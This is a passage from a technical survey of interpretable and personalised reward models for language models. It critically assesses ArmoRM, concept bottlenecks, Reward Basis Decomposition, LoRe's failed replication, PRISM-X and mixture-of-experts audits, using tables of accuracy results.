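A developer can train a reward model to predict ratings of named attributes instead of prompting a language model for every score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with ArmoRM, which adds a trained linear layer to a frozen reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The layer uses eight datasets to predict 19 attributes, including honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

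In ArmoRM, a second network takes the prompt as input and gives the 19 attributes nonnegative weights that sum to one. It can give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a mathematics problem. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for every user who asks the same question.

Most of the attributes correlate with verbosity, and because the weights can't be negative, the final score would favour long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every attribute, chosen so that the adjusted attribute no longer correlates with verbosity in UltraFeedback. This also changes what the attribute means. A response that raters found helpful because it was thorough may lose some of its helpfulness score.

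ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. The improvement can't be credited to named attributes alone, because training the second network used about a million comparisons and Wang and colleagues don't test the parts of the design separately.

Later researchers have treated ArmoRM's outputs as ready-made criteria. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for example, mixes pairs of these outputs in chosen proportions to create artificial preferences. *reward-lens* (2026) examines the model's internals and finds that its preference between two responses forms earlier, and at much less consistent depths, than in an ordinary reward model. The paper attributes this to the multi-attribute design, but a comparison of two models can't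 establish the cause.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM because its concepts repeat, different attributes are labelled on different data, and its accuracy on each concept was never checked. Their own model is a concept bottleneck, a network that first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer only on those predictions. It uses ten concepts, such as correctness and coherence. As in ArmoRM, a network that reads the prompt sets the weights.

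Labelling every pair of responses on ten concepts is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues select the labels that should teach the model most. They look for cases where plausible versions of the model confidently disagree. If one version gives a 90% probability that response A is more coherent and another gives 10%, a label would on average provide 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. If both say 50%, it would provide none. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the least informative labels score highest.)

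On UltraFeedback, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than picking labels at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same, so here too we can't tell from preference accuracy whether the concepts are right. But Laguna and colleagues generated the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, which GPT-4o had labelled, so the list was guaranteed to include every criterion behind the preferences.

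### Missing criteria and misapplied names

Real choices come with no such guarantee. For example, none of Go and colleagues' 13 criteria covers refusals, which WIMHF found to matter most on LMArena. When a criterion is missing, the regression attributes its influence to the listed criteria that correlate with it, or treats it as noise. Accuracy also rises steadily as the number of generated features grows from 5 to 50, which suggests that short lists leave out things that matter.

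A criterion's name shows the user what the designer meant to measure, but the scorer may apply it differently. GPT-3.5 rated "Robots" well below average for factuality, although a person can program robots in Java. It seems to have marked down a poor answer on every criterion it could. In another example from Go and colleagues, a response attributes the Mona Lisa to an invented painter of the late 18th century, yet its factuality score is slightly above average. A current model would probably avoid this mistake, but a better scorer can still judge helpfulness or readability differently from the user.

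Even the direction of a scale can mislead. On Go and colleagues' "biased" feature, a response that is not biased at all scores 10, so the positive coefficient means people prefer unbiased answers. A user who saw only the name and the number would think people prefer biased ones. ArmoRM also has two outputs called helpfulness, because 200 American annotators rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another by different rules. Wang and colleagues sensibly keep the two separate, but a user who wants more helpful answers would have to know which output matches their own idea of helpfulness.

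### Correlated criteria

Responses that score well on one criterion usually score well on others, and Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among their features. This makes it hard to tell which criterion people care about. For example, a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and detail a weight of 0.2 would often prefer the same response as a user with those weights swapped.

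| Difference in (helpfulness, detail) | P(A preferred), weights (0.8, 0.2) | P(A preferred), weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| (2, 1.7) | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| (−1, −0.8) | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The two sets of weights make nearly the same predictions for the first three pairs. Their predictions differ clearly only for the last pair, in which the more helpful response is the less detailed one.

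If both differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, it takes about 40 comparisons on average before the evidence favours the true weights by 20 to 1. With a correlation of 0.95, it takes about 800, far more than the median Community Alignment annotator made. Named criteria avoid the exact ties between mixtures that affect the plain reward-feature model, but a single user may never make enough comparisons to benefit.

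If the fit swaps the weights, its predictions stay nearly as accurate, but editing the weights becomes unreliable. Suppose this user wants shorter answers and sets the weight on detail to zero. Helpfulness should keep its true weight of 0.8, but after the swap it has only 0.2, so the edit removes most of what the user cares about.

Go and colleagues' coefficients for HH-RLHF show how much the weights can vary with the choice of scorer.

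| Criterion | Scored by GPT-3.5 | Scored by Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |

The same people made the same choices in both columns, yet they appear to favor readability in one and dislike it in the other. The two scorers may rate readability differently, or the regression may have shifted weight between correlated criteria. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and found that the total scores within each pair were close, but this doesn't show that the individual coefficients were stable.

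Measuring each criterion separately prevents weight from shifting between criteria, but it can credit two criteria with the same choices, as WIMHF's separate regressions can. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scores each of 13 named factors by how much more often it agrees with people's choices than disagrees. For summaries, matching the source's intent scored 0.596 and matching its formality scored 0.594, but people may care about only one of them.

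A shorter list of criteria helps. In Go and colleagues' test, six features did about as well as fourteen. A designer can also write comparisons that separate the criteria, for example by pairing a brief, helpful answer with a long, useless one. In the example above, eight comparisons of this kind provide as much evidence as the 800 ordinary ones. This works only if the scorer rates helpfulness and detail separately, and GPT-3.5's factuality score for "Robots" is a reason to check that it does.

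## Do personal weights predict personal choices?

A personal weight is worth fitting only if it predicts someone's choices better than the average weight across people does. Tests on synthetic users can't show whether it will, because the researchers build in the differences that the model then finds. Real people may share most of their tastes, or differ in ways too small to detect from a few dozen comparisons. So far, tests on real people have mostly found small gains or none.

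### Separating shared taste from personal taste

If a personal model beats an ordinary pooled one, the personal weights may not be the reason, because the two models usually differ in other ways as well. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to isolate what the personal weights add. It writes the weights of user u as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is that user's deviation from it. After training, the researchers set every deviation to zero and check how much accuracy changes.

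The three users in the accuracy and warmth example have weights (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average (0.67, 0.67). Their deviations from that average are (0.33, 0.33), (0.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 0.33). Deviations must be allowed to be negative because a user can care less than average about a quality without disliking it. Unlike LoRe, the method also lets a user's total weight be negative, for someone who is irritated by warmth.

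Training fits the features, the shared weights and the deviations together, and it penalizes large deviations. This keeps each user's weights close to the shared ones unless their choices give good reason to differ. As in LoRe, the features are linear combinations of 4,096 numbers from a frozen reward model. The reward model here is Skywork, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### No personal gain on Community Alignment

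Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 200 English-speaking Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. Annotators chose among four responses at a time. One choice can yield up to three pairs, so 225 pairs contain less information than 225 separate choices.

Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%. All the gain came from the shared weights. The personal deviations changed accuracy by an average of −0.07 percentage points, with a margin of 0.19. Two margins above that average would be a gain of only 0.3 points.

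An overly strong penalty could have suppressed real differences, so the researchers tried nine strengths, including no penalty. The deviations didn't help at any strength, nor did they for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs.

To test adaptation, the researchers then fitted the features and shared weights to 140 annotators, froze both, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60.

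| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With a personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared weights worked as well for these new people as for those in the training data, and weights fitted to each person never did better. On PRISM too, the reward fitted to a person predicted their choices no better than one fitted to another person chosen at random.

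### Would the method have noticed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find differences that exist, since a null result would mean little if it can't. They created 60 synthetic users who like some of ten concepts and dislike others, and who all judge the same responses. On one split of the data, a single shared reward predicted 52.2% of their choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

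These users are easy to tell apart because they have almost no taste in common. A second check used the embeddings of PRISM's real responses. The researchers picked a direction in the embedding space and replaced the existing preference along it with an artificial one, which was opposite for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. PRISM's small number of comparisons per person is therefore enough to reveal a strong difference.

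But the planted difference was very strong. At the weakest setting reported, it was half as long as the typical difference between two response embeddings. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically accounts for only 1/64 of that length, so the planted difference was about 32 times larger than the usual difference along such a direction. The check shows that the method can detect a large, clean split between people, but not that it can detect a mild preference for shorter answers.

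Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that people may have weaker preferences, or preferences that their model can't represent. For example, someone may want brevity only when asking for facts, or care about a quality that Skywork's numbers don't measure. More data per person may also help, since the five workers in Park and colleagues' successful test each supplied thousands of comparisons.

### Why LoRe's published accuracies did not replicate

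The null result on PRISM conflicts with the original LoRe paper, in which Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of PRISM participants' choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with that paper, they found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the language model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response by this punctuation without learning anyone's taste. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

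The code contained a second error. LoRe can penalise features for deviating from the pretrained model's reward, but the code took that reward from the wrong layer of the network.

The formatting error affected the published numbers but doesn't fully explain them. The released code gives 98% rather than the published 71%. A pooled model trained on the same text could also have used the brackets, yet its published accuracy is only 62.5%. The published runs may have used a somewhat different version of the code.

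On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorised its training pairs, predicting 99.5% of them correctly but only 61% of held-out pairs, about 3 points below Skywork alone. Eldagla and colleagues switched off LoRe's optional penalty for this test and describe that setting as the most favourable to LoRe. This is doubtful, because the penalty pulls LoRe towards Skywork's reward, which was more accurate on held-out pairs.

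### One weight on which people differ

Movva and colleagues looked for personal differences in the same dataset one feature at a time, using the readable features that WIMHF finds. They let the feature's weight vary between annotators:

P(annotator a prefers A to B) = σ(α + β_a·z + γℓ)

As in WIMHF's other regressions, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. The weights β_a follow a bell curve. Its average measures what annotators prefer overall, and its standard deviation, τ, measures how much they differ. The researchers first fitted each annotator's weight separately, then pooled the estimates, accounting for the noise in each.

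The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons a person must make before their own choices tell us as much about their weight as the population's bell curve does. Each comparison supplies at most a quarter of a unit of statistical information about a weight on a standardised feature, so the person must make at least 4/τ² comparisons.

| Feature | Average weight | Spread, τ | Comparisons needed |
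|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 23 |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 83 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 83 |
| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 0.08 | 625 |

Annotators differ far more about paragraphs and lists than about anything else. Most prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. This estimate comes from the fitted bell curve, not from a count of annotators, so it depends on preferences having that shape. For annotators who prefer paragraphs, the weight has the opposite sign from the average, so a single pooled weight would push their responses toward lists.

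The table also suggests why most personal weights don't improve predictions. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, which is enough to learn their weights for paragraphs and lists but not for the other features.

Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two halves and found similar values of τ in each. People in both halves therefore differ on the same features, but this doesn't show that a person's weight on a feature stays the same from one week to the next.

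To test prediction, they fitted a shared model to annotators with fewer than 100 annotations each. They then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs and lists for each of the more active annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The fit started from the shared weight, and τ controlled how readily it moved away. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's other conversations rose by 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. Sixteen conversations contain about 41 comparisons at the median rate Zhang and colleagues report for the dataset. With fewer conversations, picking those where the responses differed most in format worked better than picking at random.

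A developer can use the method to personalise formatting while leaving political or moral features the same for everyone. Movva and colleagues recommend this partly because adapting to a user's politics could create an echo chamber.

### Do the two results conflict?

One analysis of Community Alignment finds no benefit from personal weights and the other finds a small one. The choice of measure explains at most part of this difference. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, while AUC can also rise when pairs on the same side of 50% are ranked better. But if the model's scores follow bell curves, raising an AUC of about 0.69 by 1.1% corresponds to a gain of 0.6 to 0.8 points in accuracy, depending on whether the 1.1% is relative or absolute. Reward Basis Decomposition should have been able to detect a gain of that size.

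The features are a more likely explanation. Movva and colleagues found the feature that divides people most, then fitted one weight per person. Eldagla and colleagues fitted up to 20 weights on features selected in training mainly for how well they predicted everyone's choices. Formatting may be only a small part of those features, or Skywork's numbers may represent it poorly.

The two methods also restrain personal weights differently. Movva and colleagues set the restraint for each feature by how much people differ on it. Reward Basis Decomposition applies the same penalty in every direction, so it penalizes a deviation on formatting as much as an equally large deviation on something everyone agrees on. Loosening the penalty enough to fit the formatting preference also lets the weights fit noise in everything else.

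WIMHF also trained its shared model on the less active annotators but tested on the more active ones, which may inflate its result. If active annotators as a group dislike paragraphs more or less than the others do, adjusting each person's weight would improve prediction even if everyone in the active group had the same taste. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, given the spread between annotators.

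The results are therefore compatible. A general set of personal weights didn't help on this dataset, while one well-chosen weight probably helps a little. One could check this directly by adding the paragraph feature to Eldagla and colleagues' shared model and fitting only its weight for the same 200 annotators.

### Simulated and real users side by side

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on simulated and real users. PerSPL modifies LoRe to learn from unlabelled responses as well, by predicting whether each user would like them and training on its most confident predictions. The table shows accuracy for new users, after adaptation where the method allows it. The Reddit figures are for the version with 100 comparisons from each training worker.

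| Dataset | Users | Frozen reward model | Pooled model | LoRe | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 82.4% | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 67.4% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 64.6% | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

LoRe leads the pooled model by 5 points on PersonalLLM, where mixtures of reward models simulate users, but by only 0.3 on Chatbot Arena, where results vary by about 2 points between runs. It also leads by 4.1 points on the Reddit data, where the workers are real people, so simulated users don't fully explain the larger leads.

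None of these leads measures personal taste alone. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit, the pooled model did worse than the frozen reward model it was built on, which suggests that the pooled model had overfitted and was a weak baseline. PerSPL also trained on responses that the pooled model never received. Eldagla and colleagues show how an apparent gain from personalization can come entirely from a better shared reward.

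A dataset of real people's choices can also include simulated ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the paper that introduced PReF, reports results on a version of PRISM expanded with synthetic judgements so that each prompt has preferences from 50 users. One reason to add synthetic judgements is that real ones are scarce. *Drift* (2025) notes that no PRISM participant supplied enough data to build a reliable reward model of that person.

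In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used only real choices, made by 131 Chatbot Arena visitors and 723 PRISM participants they selected. They made the test harder by including only pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response. Three existing personal reward models scored between 54% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

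Giving Llama 3.3 70B some of the user's earlier choices raised its accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%, with a margin of about 1.2 points on each figure. This is better evidence that personal choices can be predicted than the experiment by Barreto and colleagues, in which examples in the prompt didn't help. But a person's choices also reflect what most participants like, so part of this gain may also come from shared taste.

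### The same people, two years later

The most direct evidence comes from asking people to judge models fitted to their own past choices. Judgments from other annotators or reward models are a weak substitute. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) finds that trained annotators agree only moderately about the quality of personalised responses, and that reward models trained on their ratings correlate with those ratings at only about 0.3.

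In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. They had used the original PRISM data to train a personalized version of Llama 3.1 8B. Like the reward-feature model, it represents each person as weights on a set of vectors that all users share, but it feeds the result into the model that writes the responses. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared it with a version trained on everyone's pooled choices, the unmodified Llama, and a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

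| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with unmodified Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The remaining 1.5 points are statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The two models were also trained differently, so this small advantage may not come entirely from the personal weights.

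Changing tastes might explain the small benefit, though participants reported little change. When shown their own 2023 description of how a model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and the preferences stated in PRISM had only weakly predicted choices.

People's inconsistent judgements also limit how well their choices can be predicted. Participants both rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and the same model came top in both only 68.8% of the time. Personal weights can't be expected to predict someone's choices much better than that person's own ratings do.

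Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their profile. It picked the real person's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32.3% when it had its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaged over everyone, its rankings of the four models correlated almost perfectly with people's. But when it read the real conversations, it ranked pooled training above personal training, the opposite of how people ranked them, and this is the comparison such a simulation would most need to get right.

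Personal models may also be least accurate for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personal weights. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict how individual annotators will judge a text. These models are more accurate for annotators who agree with others, and having more annotations from a person shows no significant benefit. However, some annotators who disagree with others may be careless, and no model could predict random answers.

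## Do the discovered features match human concepts?

Even if a weight predicts someone's choices, they can't edit it sensibly unless its name means what they think it means. "Paragraphs instead of a list" is fairly safe because anyone can see whether a response is a list, but "helpfulness" and "emphasis on sustainability" are easier to misunderstand. Researchers who report that learned features match human concepts may be making any of four claims, each needing different evidence.

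### Four claims about a match

| Claim | Usual test | Something that passes although people don't judge by it |
|---|---|---|
| People can describe the feature | Raters look for a common thread in the cases where the feature is strongest | Whether the user is asking about cooking |
| The description predicts the feature's values | Description fidelity | The number of words in the response |
| Changing the feature's weight has the described effect | Developers raise the weight and check which responses win | The share of letters that are vowels |
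| People judge by the feature | Experimenters change only this quality of a response and check whether people's choices change | Nothing, if the experiment is sound |

Suppose a person wants thorough answers but dislikes padding. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so a model with a word-count feature gives this person a positive weight on it. The feature is easy to describe, the description predicts its values perfectly, and raising the weight reliably selects longer responses, but the person doesn't judge by word count. WIMHF's sustainability feature, which probably stands in for irrelevance, may be a real example.

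A person can also judge by something that nobody has described. Someone may consistently prefer a certain tone without having a word for it.

The most direct evidence about what people judge by comes from experiments that change one quality at a time and ask people to choose. None of the studies below ran such an experiment. They mostly test whether features have accurate descriptions and whether changing the features has predictable effects.

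### Experts and a router

The most thorough of these tests is *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, an audit of mixture-of-experts reward models. Each expert is a simple linear formula that turns the numbers inside a frozen reward model into a score. A router, which is a small network that reads only the prompt, gives the K experts nonnegative weights π that sum to one. The reward for response A is

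r(A) = π₁r₁(A) + π₂r₂(A) + … + π_K r_K(A)

The experts' scores therefore replace the features. LoRe restricts its weights in the same way, but they depend on the user rather than the prompt.

The training loss lets the experts develop in different directions. Each expert predicts its own Bradley-Terry probability, and the loss uses the weighted average of these probabilities. Suppose two experts have equal weight. One scores both responses in a pair equally, and the other scores the rejected response 4 points higher. This loss pushes the first expert towards the preferred response about 14 times as hard as the second, which barely changes. A loss based on the averaged score would push both equally hard.

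In practice this wasn't enough. Conventionally trained routers gave all experts nearly equal weight, and the experts' judgements were strongly correlated. The researchers therefore added three terms to the loss:

- The sparsity term penalises a router for spreading weight over many experts. It uses entropy, rescaled so that equal weights score 1 and a single expert with all the weight scores 0.
- The balance term encourages equal use of the experts across a whole batch of prompts. Without it, the router can satisfy the sparsity term by sending every prompt to the same expert.
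- The diversity term penalises correlation between the experts' score gaps, so that they don't all learn the same preference.

The architecture and the training data stayed the same, so any difference between the resulting "sparse mixture" and the conventional one comes from these terms.

### Coherence: do an expert's prompts have something in common?

The first experiment used SHP, the collection of Reddit replies. The researchers grouped its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) but withheld these categories from training. They then labelled each of the five experts with the category most common among the 50 validation prompts where its weight was highest. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that belong to its category. Its specialisation is its accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on it. MiCRo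 is an earlier mixture that encourages even routing.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Categories found | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional mixture | 72.9% | 67% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 42% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 100% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Since 41% of the test prompts are academic, random routing would give a purity of about 41%. The sparse mixture's purity is far higher. It gave one expert 96.7% of the weight for a question about electrons in atomic shells. For a question about Norse paganism in Marvel comics, it gave most of the weight to the fiction expert and 18% to an academic one, which seems reasonable.

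The result depends on tuning, however. The researchers tried 27 combinations of strengths for the sparsity, balance and diversity terms, with one run each. Using sparsity and balance without diversity gave a purity of 43.2%, hardly better than random routing. Adding diversity at full strength raised purity to 85.6%, but doubling the strength of the balance term then lowered it to 67.2%. A run without any of the three terms reached 74.4%, well above the conventional mixture's average of 60.8%, so chance also affects the results. Still, nearly the same settings worked on other data and with another underlying model.

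The second experiment used 20 experts and preference-700K, a large collection of comparisons with no known categories. For each expert, a language model read the 20 prompts with the highest weight and described what they had in common. Another model judged whether 200 other prompts fitted the description. The researchers measured fidelity by correlating these judgements with the router's weights. It averaged 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the conventional mixture and 0.15 for MiCRo.

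WIMHF scored 0.21 on the same data, but the comparison is uneven. Recognising a type of question is probably easier than recognising a subtle difference between two answers. The researchers also drew half of the test prompts from the top 10% by weight, which tends to raise a correlation. Fidelity varied widely between experts: it was 0.62 for harmful or sexually explicit requests but −0.19 for software engineering advice, so prompts that fitted the latter description tended to give that expert less weight.

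Five people with at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics also rated the experts. For each of five experts per model, they saw ten prompts and then the description. They rated the sparse mixture highest, on a scale from 1 to 5, for both prompt coherence and description quality, but only the difference in coherence was statistically significant. The human ratings are therefore stronger evidence that the prompts belong together than that the descriptions capture why.

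### Correspondence: does an expert do what its description suggests?

On preference-700K, experts in the sparse mixture were on average 15.1 points more accurate on their own top prompts than the average expert was on the same prompts, compared with 0.1 points for the conventional mixture. But the sparse mixture's overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.8% versus 84.8%. So the 15.1-point gap probably arises more because experts do badly outside their own area than because they do exceptionally well inside it.

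An expert's label can also leave out topics on which that expert is more accurate than the others. In the Reddit run that the researchers describe in most detail, the expert that received most of the weight on fiction questions was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions. The router gave it only about a quarter of the weight on those questions. The researchers attribute most of the lost accuracy to mismatches like this one.

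They tested cause and effect with RPR, where a stated criterion decides which response is better. They included the criterion in the prompt during training, then removed it at test time and tried to reproduce its effect by changing the router's weights. For each criterion, they took the expert whose top prompts most often contained that criterion, set its weight to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and scaled the others down.

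At a weight of 100%, the sparse mixture corrected more than 60% of the choices it had got wrong with that expert removed. Averaged over all four weights, it corrected 4.2 percentage points more than the best alternative. An expert guessing at random would correct about half of the wrong choices, but it would also make half of the right ones wrong. The researchers report that few right choices became wrong. Experts picked at random also changed many choices, but less successfully. So part of the effect comes from differences between the experts, and part from selecting the right one.

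This is evidence that changing a weight can have the described effect. But the router reads only prompts, and it could link experts to criteria here because the prompts stated the criteria, which people rarely do when they ask a question.

### Composability: can the experts be recombined?

In the last part of the audit, the researchers froze the experts in the mixtures trained on preference-700K and adjusted only the router to fit 50 RPR comparisons for each of seven criteria. The sparse mixture's accuracy rose 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the conventional mixture's rose 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five comparisons were enough for a gain of about 14 points. The researchers conclude that more interpretable experts are also easier to recombine.

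The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. The unadapted model often did much worse than chance, because many RPR criteria favour responses that people ordinarily reject. Reversing all its choices on those criteria would by itself greatly improve its accuracy.

| Criterion | Before | Before, with every choice reversed | After 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic creativity | 30.8% | 69.2% | 74.0% |
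| User-friendliness | 40.5% | 59.5% | 55.1% |
| Humour | 29.8% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Scientific rigour | 75.0% | 25.0% | 82.5% |
| Storytelling | 40.0% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| Originality | 29.2% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 78.9% | 21.1% | 83.6% |

Reversing the model on the five criteria where it scored below 50% would alone raise its average to 69.1%, only 3 points short of the adapted model. Doing the same with the conventional mixture would raise its average to 73.3%, above the sparse one. But a router can't reverse an expert because its weights can't be negative. It can only shift weight to an expert that already disagrees with the others. The diversity term makes such disagreement more likely, whether or not the experts match concepts a person could name. Allowing negative weights might achieve much of the same gain.

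The benefit also appears smaller with other training data. When the researchers trained on LMArena votes, the sparse mixture reached 79.2% after adaptation, the conventional mixture 78.7%, and an ensemble of 20 reward models 80.0%. With simulated users from PersonalLLM, adaptation improved the sparse mixture by 2.5 points and made the conventional one slightly worse, leaving the sparse mixture 1.4 points ahead.

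The researchers also checked which expert gained the most weight for some of the criteria. For factual accuracy, it was the expert for summarising or extracting information from a text, which is plausible. For innovativeness, it was the expert for questions with "a factual error, logical fallacy, or absurd premise". The researchers call such links plausible, but almost any pairing can look meaningful in hindsight.

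### Types of question are not criteria

All 20 descriptions from preference-700K describe prompts, because the language model that wrote them saw only prompts and was instructed to describe them. One expert receives competition mathematics, another receives requests for code, and three receive requests for harmful or illegal help.

Knowing that an expert handles mathematics problems doesn't reveal whether it rewards correct answers, short ones or ones that show every step. The gap is more serious for an expert that handles harmful requests, because a user who raised its weight couldn't tell from its description whether it favours refusing or complying. The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions show where experts specialise and not how they evaluate responses, but argue that this still helps personalisation because users value different things in different contexts.

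Most of the same team addresses the problem in a follow-up. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, describe each expert from the pairs of responses on which it has the most influence. Its influence on a pair is

c = π · |r(chosen) − r(rejected)|

where π is the expert's weight and r its score. An expert with a weight of 0.9 that barely distinguishes two responses, with a gap of 0.1, has an influence of 0.09. An expert with a weight of only 0.3 but a gap of 2 has an influence of 0.6. A language model reads the prompts and both responses for the ten most influential pairs, along with which response the expert supported, and describes the pattern. The team also applies the sparsity, balance and diversity terms to these influences instead of the router's weights.

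| Result | Routing method, preference-700K | Influence method, preference-700K | Routing method, Reddit | Influence method, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of descriptions | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Expert and full model favour the same response | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Removing the expert changes the choice | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.2% |

The last two rows cover only the examples that rank highest for each expert. Descriptions based on influence predict better, and five human raters preferred them on the Reddit data. Agreement with the full model is weaker evidence, because an expert with a large influence on a choice will usually agree with it. On preference-700K, removing an expert changed only about one choice in 77, even among the examples selected for its influence. The other experts can evidently produce the same choice without it, so its description alone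 explains few decisions.

The follow-up also gives worse results for the routing method than the audit did. With 20 experts on Reddit data, experts were right about only 52.2% of their own top examples, and were 0.07 points more accurate on them than the other experts. In the audit, which used five experts on its Reddit data, that advantage was 5.6 points, so the specialisation may disappear with more experts. Wang and colleagues say their own method can't guarantee that experts correspond to meaningful preferences, because that depends on what the underlying mixture has learned.

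### Comparing a reward with named concepts

Another approach starts from a list of concepts and measures how closely a learned reward resembles each one. Eldagla and colleagues applied it to the part of the reward that all Community Alignment users share. They derived a direction for each concept from contrasting examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured its cosine similarity to the shared reward, and compared the result with the similarities of 10,000 random directions.

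Similarity to the discovered features exceeded chance for seven of eleven human concepts. It was highest for confidence (0.077), helpfulness (0.065) and fluency (0.062). Diversity, formatting, factuality and repetition also exceeded chance, though the similarity for repetition was negative. Sycophancy, safety, values and creativity did not.

These similarities are unlikely to be accidents. When the researchers randomly swapped which response people had preferred and fitted the reward again, no concept passed. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, so even a small similarity can exceed chance. A similarity of 0.077 means the confidence direction accounts for about 0.6% of the squared length of the reward direction. These results therefore don't show that the users' shared taste consists of these seven concepts.

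The list also depends on which model wrote the examples. When a second model wrote them, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but diversity no longer passed. For repetition, even the sign of the result is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging over several models.

The reward direction is also uncertain. When the researchers split 941 users into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each half, the two rewards had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92 and they predicted choices about equally well. Many directions can therefore produce nearly the same judgements, so a small similarity to a named concept may reflect one particular fit rather than what the users have in common.

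A better test would check how a reward scores answers that differ only in the feature it is supposed to favour. A reward for confidence, for example, should score confident answers above otherwise identical hesitant ones, including when several different models write the answers. This would show what the reward responds to, though people might still have had other reasons for the choices used to train it.

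### Information that a reward model contains but may not use

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether ordinary reward models represent named qualities. In a technique called probing, they freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier on the numbers it computes just before its final score. The classifier predicts human-assigned labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

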